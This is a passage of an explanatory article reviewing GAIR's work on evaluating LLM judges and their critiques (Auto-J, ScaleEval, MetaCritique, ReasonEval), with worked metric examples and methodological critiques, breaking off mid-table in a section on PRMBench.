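# GAIR's research on judging AI judges and their critiques

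## LLM judges and how a judge is tested

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares the outputs of language models. Developers use such judges to rank chatbots, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to supply the training signal when they tune a model towards answers that people prefer. Tasks such as drafting an email or planning an event have no answer key, so the obvious way to grade an attempt is to ask people. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) gives the usual reason for using a model instead, which is that human grading at scale is expensive and slow. A model is faster and cheaper, but it may not grade well, so people test judges.

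Some judges return only a verdict, which is a score or a choice between two answers. Others also write a critique, which names the answer's faults and may suggest repairs. A developer who gets only a score of 5 has to guess what went wrong, but a critique gives her a claim she can check, such as that the third line of a program divides by zero. Such claims are important for scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people supervise AI systems whose outputs they cannot reliably assess unaided. Someone who would never find the bug in ten thousand lines of code may be able to confirm it once a critique points to the line. But a false critique can send her to the wrong line or lead her to reject sound work.

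The Generative AI Research Lab, or GAIR, describes itself as part of the Shanghai Innovation Institute, with joint effort from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Pengfei Liu is the senior researcher on its judge papers, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists him as an associate professor working on the generation and evaluation of language. Five of the lab's works matter here. Auto-J is a judge that writes critiques, and ScaleEval tests a judge's verdicts. MetaCritique scores critiques, ReasonEval scores each step of a mathematical solution, and Safety-J uses critique scores to train a judge.

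### Auto-J, a judge that explains itself

In 2023 the strongest judges were commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Researchers paid for each call, and their results were hard to reproduce because the company could change the model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) offered an open alternative in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*. They trained their 13-billion-parameter judge, Auto-J, from Meta's LLaMA-2-13B-chat.

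Li and colleagues first sorted chatbot requests into 58 scenarios, including summarization, code, creative writing and a catch-all called "others", and wrote 332 grading criteria for them. The criteria for "planning" ask whether the steps are feasible and whether the plan covers the essentials. Next they took queries from public datasets in which people had already marked the better of two model answers. They gave GPT-4 the scenario's criteria and had it compare the same two answers and explain its choice. They discarded samples where GPT-4's choice contradicted the human label, which left 3,436 comparisons for training. They used the human labels to check only GPT-4's choices, not its reasons, so a sample with the right choice and a bad argument could stay in the training data.

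In another 960 examples, GPT-4 assessed a single answer. It wrote one critique using the criteria and another without them, then merged the two and gave a rating. The critiques written with the criteria were longer and followed them closely, while the others included details the criteria didn't cover.

Auto-J has two modes. In pairwise comparison, it reads a query and two answers, explains what distinguishes them, and picks a winner or declares a tie. In single-response evaluation, it reads one answer, writes a critique and ends with a rating. The user does not supply criteria in either mode. In early experiments, models that had the criteria in their input often just paraphrased them, so Li and colleagues removed the criteria from the training inputs and had the model learn them from GPT-4's judgments.

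The main test of the pairwise mode used 1,392 comparisons, 24 for each scenario, each with a human preference label. LLM judges tend to favour an answer for its position, first or second, so the researchers ran every comparison twice with the answers swapped. A judge earned credit only if both runs gave the same verdict and that verdict matched the person's. Under this strict rule Auto-J agreed with people 54.8% of the time, against 61.9% for GPT-4 and 42.7% for ChatGPT. (A judge that answered "tie" every time would have scored about 27%.)

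Li and colleagues also had four graduate students compare Auto-J's critiques with those of other models on 232 answers. The students preferred Auto-J's critique to GPT-4's in 46.1% of cases and GPT-4's in 36.2%. That is a respectable result for a small model, but it measures only which critique readers liked better, and they can like a critique that is wrong. The researchers noticed a similar problem when GPT-4 compared the critiques. It almost never declared a tie, and they suggest it may have given less weight to the content because Auto-J's critiques were clearly structured.

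### Measuring agreement

Testing an evaluator goes by the name of meta-evaluation. The usual method is to take a set of comparisons that people have already decided, have the judge decide them too, and count the matches. Chern, Chern and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?*, write the count as a formula. Let Eᵢ be the judge's verdict on comparison i and Gᵢ the gold-standard verdict, each equal to 1 if the first answer is better, 0 for a tie and −1 if the second is better. The example-level agreement over n comparisons is then

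META(E) = (1/n) × Σ δ(Eᵢ, Gᵢ)

where δ is 1 when the two verdicts are identical and 0 otherwise. Five invented comparisons show how it works:

| Comparison | Experts (G) | Judge (E) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is 3, so the agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. The formula penalizes the judge equally for reversing the experts' verdict in comparison 2 and for the milder error of picking a winner in a tie in comparison 4. Chern and colleagues also define a system-level agreement, which requires only that the most frequent verdict be the same on both sides. In the table, the most frequent verdict is 1 for both the experts and the judge, so system-level agreement is perfect even though the judge got two of the five comparisons wrong. Such errors are tolerable in a leaderboard but not for someone who has to act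 on a single verdict.

The expensive part of testing a judge is the human labelling, which has to be done again for every new task. In practice, people often skip this step and use the judge unvetted. ScaleEval, the method that Chern and colleagues published in January 2024, replaces most of the human labelling with a debate among models. Three models first judge each comparison separately, each giving a verdict and a justification of under 150 words. Each then reads the other two models' verdicts and reasons, comments on them, and keeps or changes its own verdict. If the three still disagree after the last round, a person reads their arguments and decides. The outcome serves as the gold standard for testing any other judge.

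### Does the debate stand in for experts?

A substitute for human labels needs to be checked against human labels, a step Chern and colleagues call meta-meta-evaluation. Their debaters were GPT-4-Turbo, Claude-2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The compared answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-Instant and Gemini-Pro, three models of roughly similar quality. The human experts were seven Carnegie Mellon students with relevant expertise, working in groups of three per scenario. They made 120 final judgments, 30 in each of four scenarios. Each scenario had its own criterion: helpfulness for brainstorming, interpretability for coding, reasoning for maths and creativity for writing.

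Each cell in the table shows agreement with the experts, first for the debate and then for GPT-4-Turbo judging alone.

| Scenario | GPT-3.5-Turbo v Claude-Instant | Claude-Instant v Gemini-Pro | GPT-3.5-Turbo v Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 0.600 / 0.633 | 0.667 / 0.533 | 0.733 / 0.600 |
| Coding | 0.733 / 0.700 | 0.833 / 0.600 | 0.833 / 0.733 |
| Maths | 0.867 / 0.600 | 0.767 / 0.667 | 0.867 / 0.767 |
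| Writing | 0.700 / 0.667 | 0.733 / 0.633 | 0.767 / 0.667 |

The debate came closer to the experts in 11 of the 12 comparisons, averaging 0.76 against 0.65. It did best in coding and maths, where answers are more clearly right or wrong. Claude-2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, judging alone, did worse than GPT-4-Turbo almost everywhere.

Each cell has only 30 items, so a gap of 0.033 is a single item, and a rate of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.15. No single cell proves much, but a pattern that holds in 11 of 12 cells is harder to attribute to chance. The twelve cells add up to 360 comparisons, but Chern and colleagues report only 120 judgments and do not explain the difference.

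The comparison is also a little uneven, because a person could step in when the debating models deadlocked, but not when GPT-4-Turbo judged alone. Some of the debate's lead may therefore be due to human help, and the paper doesn't report how often a person stepped in. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also on the panel while its own answers were being judged.

A bigger problem arises in the next experiment, where Chern and colleagues used the debate's results as the gold standard for ranking single judges. GPT-4-Turbo came first with an average agreement of 0.780, ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo (0.629), Auto-J (0.619) and Claude-2 (0.607). But GPT-4-Turbo had been one of the debaters, so the test partly measured its agreement with itself. A rough check is possible because four pairings of scenario and criterion appear in both experiments for the same two models' answers. On those, GPT-4-Turbo's average agreement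 was 0.76 with the debate but only 0.65 with the human experts. The other two debaters also agreed more with the debate than with the experts. This could also be because language models share preferences that the experts lack. Either way, using the debate as the standard favors the debaters over Auto-J, the only ranked judge that took no part in it.

### Garbled instructions

Chern and colleagues also tested how far a judge depends on the wording of its criteria. They took the normal grading scale, which runs from "Not Helpful" to "Highly Helpful" with a description of each level, and altered it in five ways. They cut the opening labels, swapped letters for symbols, shuffled the words, spelled every word backwards, or blanked out letters. Then they measured the judge's agreement with the debate again.

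Averaged over four scenarios, GPT-4-Turbo's agreement fell from 0.77 with the intact criteria to 0.63 with blanked letters and 0.62 with symbols. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 0.56 to 0.44 with blanked letters. Claude-2's fell from 0.56 to 0.22. Much of that drop came from Claude-2 declining about half the questions when letters were missing or replaced by symbols, often saying that any judgment would risk being arbitrary.

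Chern and colleagues interpret steady agreement as resilience and Claude-2's behaviour as confusion, which seems premature. A judge that cannot read the criteria and says so has arguably done the right thing. One that carries on as before may be grading by its own general sense of quality and making little use of the criteria. GPT-4-Turbo may also have deciphered the damaged text. The agreement rate does not show which explanation is correct.

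### Judges in 2025 and 2026

On narrow questions, newer models agree with people far more often than the models in those tests did. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, a GPT-5.5 judge matched human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions about whether an agent's work met specific requirements. In *SlackBench* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge matched them on 95.8% of 264 decisions. Open-ended scoring remains harder. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), a MiniMax-M2.7 judge came within 0.25 of the average human score on 68.8% of 48 samples, while two human scorers came that close to each other on 97.9%.

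Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduce *AgencyBench*, a GAIR benchmark that tests AI agents on long real-world tasks. They argue that realistic tasks still depend on human feedback, which creates a bottleneck in collecting and evaluating agents' runs automatically.

With two Yale researchers, Pengfei Liu also co-wrote the 2025 study of judges, which found that models that judge well also answer well. Across 15 models, with GPT-4o's preferences as the standard, the rankings for judging and answering had a correlation of 0.97 on a set of hard, mostly technical questions. Liu and colleagues first discarded every comparison in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. That removed 50.7% of the comparisons on the hard set and 58.3% on a more open-ended one. The filter is sensible, since many of those pairs were probably too close to call, but the high correlation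 covers only the clearer half of the cases.

### Right verdict, wrong reasons

The agreement figures so far cover only verdicts, which are a small part of what a judge produces when it also writes critiques. When the Auto-J researchers trained a version of their model to give only the final decision, it agreed with people 55.0% of the time, practically the same as the full model's 54.8%. They took this as good news, because writing explanations did not make the verdicts less accurate. It also means that the agreement rate does not show whether the explanations are any good.

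A judge can pick the response people prefer and still give false reasons for its choice, as Auto-J does in one of the examples Li and colleagues chose to showcase it. A user asks for an email telling the family about flights for Thanksgiving, arriving on November 22 and leaving on the 30th. People and Auto-J both preferred the second of two drafts, so the agreement formula gives Auto-J's judgment a 1, whether or not its reasons are true. One of its reasons is that the second draft gives more detail, such as the arrival and departure dates, but both drafts give both dates, and the second adds only the days of the week. Auto-J also calls the first draft the more formal and serious one, though its subject line begins "Exciting News". It overlooks a real fault in that draft, which says that a flight itinerary is attached when the user never mentioned one.

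## How MetaCritique scores a critique

Some of Auto-J's comments on the Thanksgiving email are false, and they miss a real fault. MetaCritique, another GAIR method, scores critiques by checking for both kinds of problem. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) define a good critique as one that makes true statements and leaves out nothing important. They measure the two qualities separately and then combine them.

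### The three steps

GPT-4 carries out every step. It first writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review, which serve as standards for scoring. GPT-4 writes these references because people rarely do, as the work takes so long. For the reference critique, it is given only the question and the answer under review, so it has to find the faults itself.

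Next, GPT-4 splits the reference critique and the critique being tested into atomic information units (AIUs), the smallest statements that make sense on their own. The number of AIUs roughly measures how much information a critique contains.

GPT-4 then checks the AIUs one at a time. For each AIU in the tested critique, it consults the question, the answer under review and the reference answer, reasons in writing, and decides whether the statement is true. Its instructions treat the question as always right and the answer under review as the least reliable text. The reference answer ranks in between, because it too may contain mistakes. For each AIU in the reference critique, GPT-4 decides whether the tested critique states or implies it. The scores are

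precision P = true AIUs in the tested critique ÷ all AIUs in the tested critique

recall R = reference AIUs that the tested critique covers ÷ all reference AIUs

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A critique with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 of only 0.18, so a critique that makes only one safe remark doesn't score well.

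### Kevin and Nick

The paper's worked example is a fill-in-the-blank question. Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and a model has to say which one. It picks Kevin, then explains that Kevin is uninjured and Nick is in bed, which contradicts its own choice. Vicuna-33B, an open model, wrote the critique being tested. It calls the answer correct and asks only for a clearer justification. GPT-4 split it into seven AIUs, paraphrased here:

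| AIU of the tested critique | True? |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | No |
| The justification is unclear | Yes |
| The justification could be better | Yes |
| It should focus on Kevin being versatile because he is uninjured | No |
| Kevin can do various activities | Yes |
| Nick is injured and in bed | Yes |
| The explanation should be clearer and shorter | Yes |

The reference critique has five:

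| AIU of the reference critique | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The answer is incorrect | No |
| The right answer is Nick | No |
| The question implies that the injured person is less versatile | Yes |
| The model seems to have misunderstood the context | No |
| The model should interpret the context correctly before answering | Yes |

Precision is 5/7 and recall is 2/5, so

F1 = 2 × (5/7 × 2/5) ÷ (5/7 + 2/5) = 20/39 ≈ 0.51

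The paper's figure prints 10/39, which omits the factor of 2 in its own formula.

The last "yes" in the second table is generous, since Vicuna's critique never suggests that the model misread anything. If that label were "no", recall would drop to 1/5 and F1 to 0.31. With so few AIUs, one debatable label can change the score a lot.

A bigger problem is that every AIU counts equally. The critique is wrong about what a user most needs to know, whether the answer is right, yet its precision is still 5/7. A critique consisting only of "The answer is wrong. It should be Nick." would make two true statements and cover two of the five reference points. Its F1 would be 4/7, or 0.57, barely higher than that of the first critique, which endorses a wrong answer.

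*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later fixed this by scoring critiques that end in a choice between two answers and giving no credit for a critique's content when the choice is wrong.

### Agreement with human labels

Sun and colleagues tested MetaCritique on 100 question-answer pairs from Shepherd, a collection of flawed model answers with critiques. The pairs cover question answering, reasoning, summarization and entailment (deciding whether one statement follows from another). They left out tasks such as code generation, where a critic needs tools to find the errors. Each pair had one critique by a person and two by language models, for a total of 300.

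Two postgraduate students labelled the AIUs for truth and coverage, and a third reviewed their work. To see how well a person could do, another postgraduate repeated the task on 100 randomly chosen AIUs. The table shows how often each matched the final human labels.

| | Truth, human critiques | Truth, model critiques | Coverage, human critiques | Coverage, model critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
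| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 88.0% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4 without a reference answer written beforehand | 86.4% | 81.5% | – | – |
| Postgraduate | 90% | 86% | 86% | 85% |

GPT-4 did about as well as the postgraduate. The best open model on the truth task, WizardLM-70B, scored 79.8% on human critiques and 72.3% on model critiques.

The students' labels also yield an F1 for each critique, which Sun and colleagues call the gold score. MetaCritique's own F1 had a correlation with it of 0.841 for human critiques and 0.886 for model critiques. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 to rate each critique directly from 1 to 7, and those ratings correlated with the gold score at only 0.508 and 0.390. When the task was to pick the better of two model critiques, MetaCritique agreed with the gold score 77% of the time and the direct rating 33%. (Tossing a coin would give about 50%. The direct rating probably produced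 many ties, but the paper doesn't say how it counted them.)

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the students worked from the same GPT-4 reference answers, reference critiques and AIUs as the method they were checking. If GPT-4's reference critique missed a serious fault, neither score reflected it. The correlations show that GPT-4 can apply the AIU procedure much as people do, but not whether the procedure picks out good critiques.

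The comparison is also unfair to the direct rating, which measures something different from F1, and arguably more useful, so it was bound to do worse when F1 was the standard. The rating instructions in Sun and colleagues' appendix allow at most 3 out of 7 for a critique that misjudges whether the answer is right, and give a 2 for a plainly wrong judgment. Vicuna's critique of the Kevin answer would therefore rate near the bottom of that scale, yet its F1 of 0.51 is not far below 0.58, the average gold score for model critiques.

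### Do better scores lead to better answers?

Sun and colleagues also ran a test that depends much less on AIUs. They had GPT-4 revise each flawed answer twice, using a different critique each time, and people chose the better revision. The revision based on the critique that MetaCritique scored higher won 51% of the time, tied 22% and lost 27%.

This evidence is more independent because the people compared finished answers for accuracy, relevance and conciseness, without having to accept GPT-4's list of what a critique should contain. If the test covered all 100 pairs, a split of 51 to 27 would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. Still, the higher-scoring critique led to the worse answer in more than a quarter of cases.

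GPT-4 wrote the revisions, under instructions to follow every suggestion in the critique. It may have found it easier to follow critiques that resembled its own. The test also didn't include revisions made without a critique, so it can't show how much the better critique helped beyond giving GPT-4 another try.

When people compared the revisions, the critique with the higher direct rating won only 24% of the time and lost 47%, worse than picking at random. When GPT-4 compared them, the same method won 44% and lost 29%, nearly matching MetaCritique's 48% and 30%. The paper does not explain this reversal. MetaCritique's 51-to-27 result does not depend on the direct rating, but the size of its lead over that method depends heavily on who judged the revisions.

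### Length, or likeness to GPT-4?

Sun and colleagues used MetaCritique to rank several sources of critiques. SelFee and UltraCM are open models trained to give feedback, as is Auto-J.

| Source of critiques | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 76.43 | 70.65 | 71.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.79 | 64.27 | 68.72 |
| UltraCM | 73.64 | 66.77 | 67.79 |
| People | 83.19 | 60.65 | 64.02 |
| SelFee | 69.56 | 51.05 | 54.22 |

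Human critiques were the most accurate but ranked fourth of five because they covered less of the reference critique. They averaged 3.31 AIUs, compared with 8.10 for the model critiques in the test set and 7.02 for the references.

The formulas favour length somewhat. An extra true statement cannot lower recall, and it raises precision unless precision is already perfect. If Vicuna had added three trivial true statements about Kevin and Nick, such as that the question offers two options, its precision would have risen from 5/7 to 8/10 and its F1 from 0.51 to 0.53.

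Writing longer critiques seems to have helped the models little. By the students' labels, human critiques covered about 3.4 of the seven reference points on average and model critiques about 3.7. The models used more than twice as many statements, and more of those statements were false. Average F1 was almost the same, at 58.24 for people and 58.20 for models. F1 does not reward brevity, though a reader with limited time would presumably prefer the human critiques.

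Auto-J's similarity to GPT-4 is a more plausible explanation for its lead. Auto-J learned to write critiques from examples by GPT-4, and recall measures how many of GPT-4's points a critique repeats. If a person notices a real fault that GPT-4 overlooked, the remark counts toward precision but not recall. The experiment has no reference critiques written by people, so it cannot distinguish thoroughness from similarity to GPT-4.

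Newer work has the same ambiguity. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained models on explanations written by GPT-5, then scored the models' explanations for overlap with other GPT-5 explanations. F1 rose to 0.755, from 0.637 for the best model without that training. The gain may reflect both better criticism and closer imitation of GPT-5.

Sun and colleagues partly address this concern by having two postgraduates rate GPT-4's references from 1 to 7. The reference answers averaged 6.51 and the reference critiques 6.56. The references were therefore good, but a critique could earn a 7 by naming the most important errors and suggesting useful repairs, without including everything worth saying. The high ratings also apply to questions that GPT-4 could mostly answer. On harder questions, a wrong reference answer could lead GPT-4 to mark a true criticism as false.

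The researchers say that recall does not suit creative tasks. There can be many good ways to improve a poem, and no single reference critique will contain them all.

### Reasons written by people

One remedy is to have people supply the reference points. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to split the reasons experts wrote when comparing two answers into separate points. A judge comparing the same answers must give a fixed number of reasons, for example five, and another model counts how many of the experts' points they match. Each reason can match only one expert point, so the judge can't gain extra credit with a long list or one vague complaint.

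In one example, a user wants short advertisements for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both pick the set of ads the expert preferred. The expert gave four reasons, including that the losing set never names the product and exceeds the length limit. o3 recovers three of these, while o3-mini recovers none and praises emoji and labels instead. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the experts' points overall.

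This score is a form of recall, so it does not penalize a judge for adding false reasons or reward a judge for adding true ones that the expert left out.

Checking that a judge's reasons support its verdict is not enough. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with people's preferences and written reasons in seven languages. It found that judges could give reasons that fitted their own verdicts even when those verdicts contradicted people's preferences.

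### Scoring the correction

Another approach scores a critique by whether it leads to a correct answer, without using a reference critique. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) first examined CriticBench, an older benchmark that counts a critique as good if its verdict on the solution is correct. Human raters found that 26% of the critiques had the correct verdict but were of low quality. These made up nearly a third of all critiques with the correct verdict.

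RealCritic has 2,093 solutions to maths and multiple-choice problems, about half of them wrong. A model reads a solution, critiques it and writes a corrected one, and the score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer. A model that changed nothing would score about 50%. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 65.6% and GPT-4o 55.1%.

The method doesn't require anyone to decide what a critique should say, but it measures problem-solving along with criticism. The same model writes the critique and the correction, so it may write a useless critique and still solve the problem. Tang and colleagues adjusted their instructions and added a check to discourage this. Critiquing can also make a model worse at solving the problem. GPT-4o solved 58.6% of the problems when it worked alone, and slightly fewer when it had to read and critique someone else's solution. MetaCritique's revision test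 separates the two skills better, because GPT-4 made every revision and only the critique changed.

### Counsel: people check the critiques directly

Many critiques now concern AI agents, which work through long, multi-step tasks and rarely produce a single answer that can be checked against a key. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) returned to human checking. They had models act as customer-support and data-science agents, and had LLM judges assess every step. Qwen3-235B served as both agent and judge. The judges explained each error they flagged. Three data scientists, each with over ten years' experience, then labelled the flags as "spot on", correctly located but poorly reasoned, or unwarranted.

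On the 15 runs that all three labelled, their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Adding up the paper's counts for each judge gives:

| Judge | Flags | Spot on | Right location, poor reasoning | Unwarranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
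| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

According to the paper's abstract, the strongest judge reached about 88% agreement on location and 65% on reasoning. Qwen3's totals are close to the first figure but below the second. For all three judges, about a quarter of the flags pointed to a real error but explained it badly, which a test of location alone would miss. Extra reasoning effort helped GPT-OSS-120B mainly by reducing its unwarranted flags.

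The labels may be a little harsh. The data scientists could read the whole run, while each judge saw only the run up to the step in question, so a reasonable suspicion could look wrong in hindsight.

Counsel avoids MetaCritique's dependence on a model's references, but its data scientists needed 20 to 30 minutes per run, even though they checked only the flagged steps. They did not search the other steps for missed errors, so Counsel measures precision but not recall. Qwen3 has narrowly the highest precision in the table, yet it made only 148 spot-on criticisms, while GPT-OSS-120B at high effort made 250 on the same agents' work.

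## How ReasonEval scores the steps of a solution

Maths problems usually come with an answer key, so the easy way to grade a model's solution is to compare its final answer with the key. This method accepts false positive solutions, which reach the right answer despite at least one wrong step. Students who copy these solutions learn a bad method, and developers who reward a model for every right answer also reward the wrong steps behind some of them.

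### Right answers from wrong steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted a small model's false positives into six kinds. In one, the model is right by luck, as when it crosses out both sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In another, the error doesn't affect the answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the problem asks only for |x|. In others, the model skips a justification. It divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, assumes that a triangle is equilateral, or infers a general rule from three cases. In the last kind, the "miracle step", the model gives the right answer after working that doesn't lead to it.

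Mang and colleagues suspect that the model partly remembers these answers from its training data. They had it list its 64 likeliest answers to each problem without any working. The right answer was on the list for 83% of the miracle-step problems and 63% of the other false positives. That fits their explanation, though allowing 64 guesses makes the test lenient.

### Three labels, two scores

Xia, Li and colleagues introduced ReasonEval in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), which the AI conference AAAI published in 2025. ReasonEval is a process reward model, meaning it is trained to score each step of a solution and not only the final answer. Developers mostly use such models to pick the best of several solutions or to supply rewards in training, but Xia and colleagues wanted one that finds errors. Finding an error requires a cutoff between right and wrong, whereas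 a model can pick the better of two solutions just by scoring it higher.

The training data came from PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. GPT-4 wrote these solutions to problems from MATH, a competition-style collection. The labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and helped solve the problem, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative if it was wrong.

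Xia and colleagues took existing language models and replaced the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a probability for each of the three labels. The model reads the problem and the solution and gives its probabilities at the end of each step. It writes no critique, so it can point to a bad line but can't say what is wrong with it. The scores for step i are

validityᵢ = p(positive) + p(neutral)

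redundancyᵢ = p(neutral)

A whole solution takes the lowest validity and the highest redundancy of any of its steps.

Here is how that works for the lucky 16/64 solution, with invented probabilities:

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. We have to simplify 16/64. | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2. Cancel the 6 above and the 6 below. | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
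| 3. This leaves 1/4. | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The solution's validity is 0.15 and its redundancy 0.70. In most of their tests, Xia and colleagues counted a step as wrong if its validity was below 0.5 and as redundant if its redundancy was above 0.15, so ReasonEval would flag step 2 as wrong and step 1 as redundant. If validity were averaged instead, the solution would score 0.67 and pass. Taking the minimum prevents two good steps from hiding a bad one, but it also gives a long, sound solution more chances to be flagged by mistake.

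### Finding the wrong step

Xia and colleagues built a dataset, MR-MATH, to test ReasonEval. Undergraduates with a solid background in mathematics checked 159 solutions by two families of maths models, Abel (from GAIR itself) and WizardMath. All 159 had the right final answer, so a judge could not identify the flawed solutions by checking the answer alone. The students found errors in 83 solutions and marked the first wrong step in each. To test whether ReasonEval could detect redundancy, Xia and colleagues used 300 solutions from PRM800K's test set, half of which had redundant steps.

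The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the faulty and the sound items. "Solution" means deciding whether a solution has a fault anywhere, and "step" means finding it. Math-Shepherd is an earlier process reward model.

| Judge | Wrong, solution | Wrong, step | Redundant, solution | Redundant, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval, from Llemma-34B | 79.6 | 77.5 | 58.3 | 57.5 |
| ReasonEval, from WizardMath-7B-V1.1 | 78.6 | 73.9 | 61.6 | 59.7 |
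| ReasonEval, from Mistral-7B | 78.0 | 68.6 | 60.7 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 57.1 | 54.2 |
| Math-Shepherd, from Mistral-7B | 70.1 | 60.0 | 50.4 | 42.7 |

ReasonEval's clearest advantage is in finding the wrong step, where the 34-billion-parameter version leads GPT-4 by 16.5 points. At the solution level it leads by 6.4 points, or roughly ten of the 159 solutions. No judge does well at identifying redundant steps. People can reasonably disagree about whether a step was necessary, and developers had probably trained the models more for correctness than for brevity.

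Math-Shepherd and one version of ReasonEval both started from Mistral-7B, so comparing them is informative. Math-Shepherd had about six times as many labelled solutions, but a program produced its labels by estimating how often a step leads to the correct final answer. A wrong step that tends to lead to the correct answer can therefore get a good label, and MR-MATH consists of solutions with correct final answers.

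Starting models that solved more MATH problems generally became better at finding errors, although the 34B model found errors best without being the best solver. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) similarly found that GPT-4 and GPT-5 judged steps much better on problems they could solve themselves. However, both models often failed to find the error in someone else's solution even when they had solved the problem.

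Xia and colleagues also report that the minimum works much better than an average for combining validity scores, but their evidence has a flaw. They compare the options by AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random sound item above a random faulty one. The appendix figures for the minimum are identical to the paper's step-level results for all seven models, and step-level results don't involve combining scores. In the paper's solution-level results, the minimum scores 90.8 for the 34B version and the geometric mean scores 90.3. For the WizardMath version, the geometric mean is higher, at 87.9 against 87.5. The minimum is still a sensible choice, but its advantage for the strongest versions is tiny.

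A second test, MR-GSM8K, used grade-school word problems, about 1,400 in their original form and 1,400 in reverse, where the solver gets the answer and has to recover a missing number. Math-Shepherd, unlike ReasonEval, had been trained on labelled solutions to problems of this kind. In judging whole solutions, Math-Shepherd came first on the original problems, with an F1 of 86.0 against 81.7 for GPT-4 and 81.0 for ReasonEval-34B. It also led on the reversed ones, with 77.2 to ReasonEval's 76.1. In finding the wrong step, Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-34B scored about the same on the original problems (73.4 and 73.5), but on the reversed ones Math-Shepherd dropped to 59.6 and ReasonEval to 69.3.

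### More right answers, same share of bad working

Xia and colleagues then used ReasonEval-34B to grade ten maths models, sampling 100 solutions per MATH problem from each. The false positive rate is the share of right answers that came with at least one wrong step. Eight of the ten:

| Model | Right answers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, trained on PRM800K | 7.4% | 40.6% |
| WizardMath-13B | 10.9% | 31.3% |
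| LLaMA-2-70B, trained on PRM800K | 14.7% | 21.8% |
| Abel-13B | 15.2% | 29.8% |
| WizardMath-70B | 18.7% | 16.5% |
| Abel-70B | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Abel-7B-002 | 30.0% | 22.8% |
| WizardMath-7B-V1.1 | 31.0% | 16.7% |

The share of right answers that contain wrong steps falls at first as models improve, then stays at around 20%. WizardMath-7B-V1.1 solved far more problems than WizardMath-70B, but that share was almost the same for both. Xia and colleagues conclude that better accuracy does not guarantee better reasoning.

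That is true, but the comparison is a little unfair to the stronger model, which solved more problems and so presumably harder ones, where there is more room for a wrong step. Multiplying the columns shows that it also produced many more sound solutions. About 26% of its attempts were right with no flagged step, compared with 16% for WizardMath-70B.

The exact rates depend on the cutoff, which was 0.25 in this experiment instead of 0.5. People checked one solution per problem for two of the models and found false positive rates of 29.2% for Abel-13B and 28.3% for WizardMath-13B, close to ReasonEval's 29.8% and 31.3%. Xia and colleagues had used those same human checks to help choose the 0.25 cutoff, which partly explains the close match. Similar rates also don't show that ReasonEval and the people objected to the same solutions.

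Redundancy scores were usually higher for the Abel models because they tend to begin by restating the problem. ReasonEval doesn't count this as progress, though a student might find it helpful. Solutions with wrong answers were also more redundant, perhaps because a model adds unnecessary steps when it can't find a useful next step.

### Filtering training data

A step judge can also filter training data. Xia and colleagues took 10,000 solutions by GPT-3.5-turbo and removed those with a validity below 0.5 or a redundancy above 0.15, which left 56.7%. Mistral-7B solved 22.0% of MATH problems when trained on the remaining solutions, almost the same as the 22.2% it solved when trained on the full set. It averaged 20.0% when trained on random subsets of the same size.

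The filter therefore cut the training data by almost half with little loss, but it did not make the model better at getting answers. The working seemed to improve, with average validity on right answers rising from 65.2 to 67.8 and redundancy falling from 27.4 to 22.5. But these scores come from ReasonEval itself, and a model trained on solutions that ReasonEval rates highly should be expected to produce more of them.

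### Tests by other researchers

In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 6,216 solutions. They took fully correct solutions and had GPT-4o insert particular kinds of errors, such as circular reasoning or a missing condition. Their overall score combines accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, and random guessing scores 50.

| Judge | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Overall score |
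|---|---|---|---|
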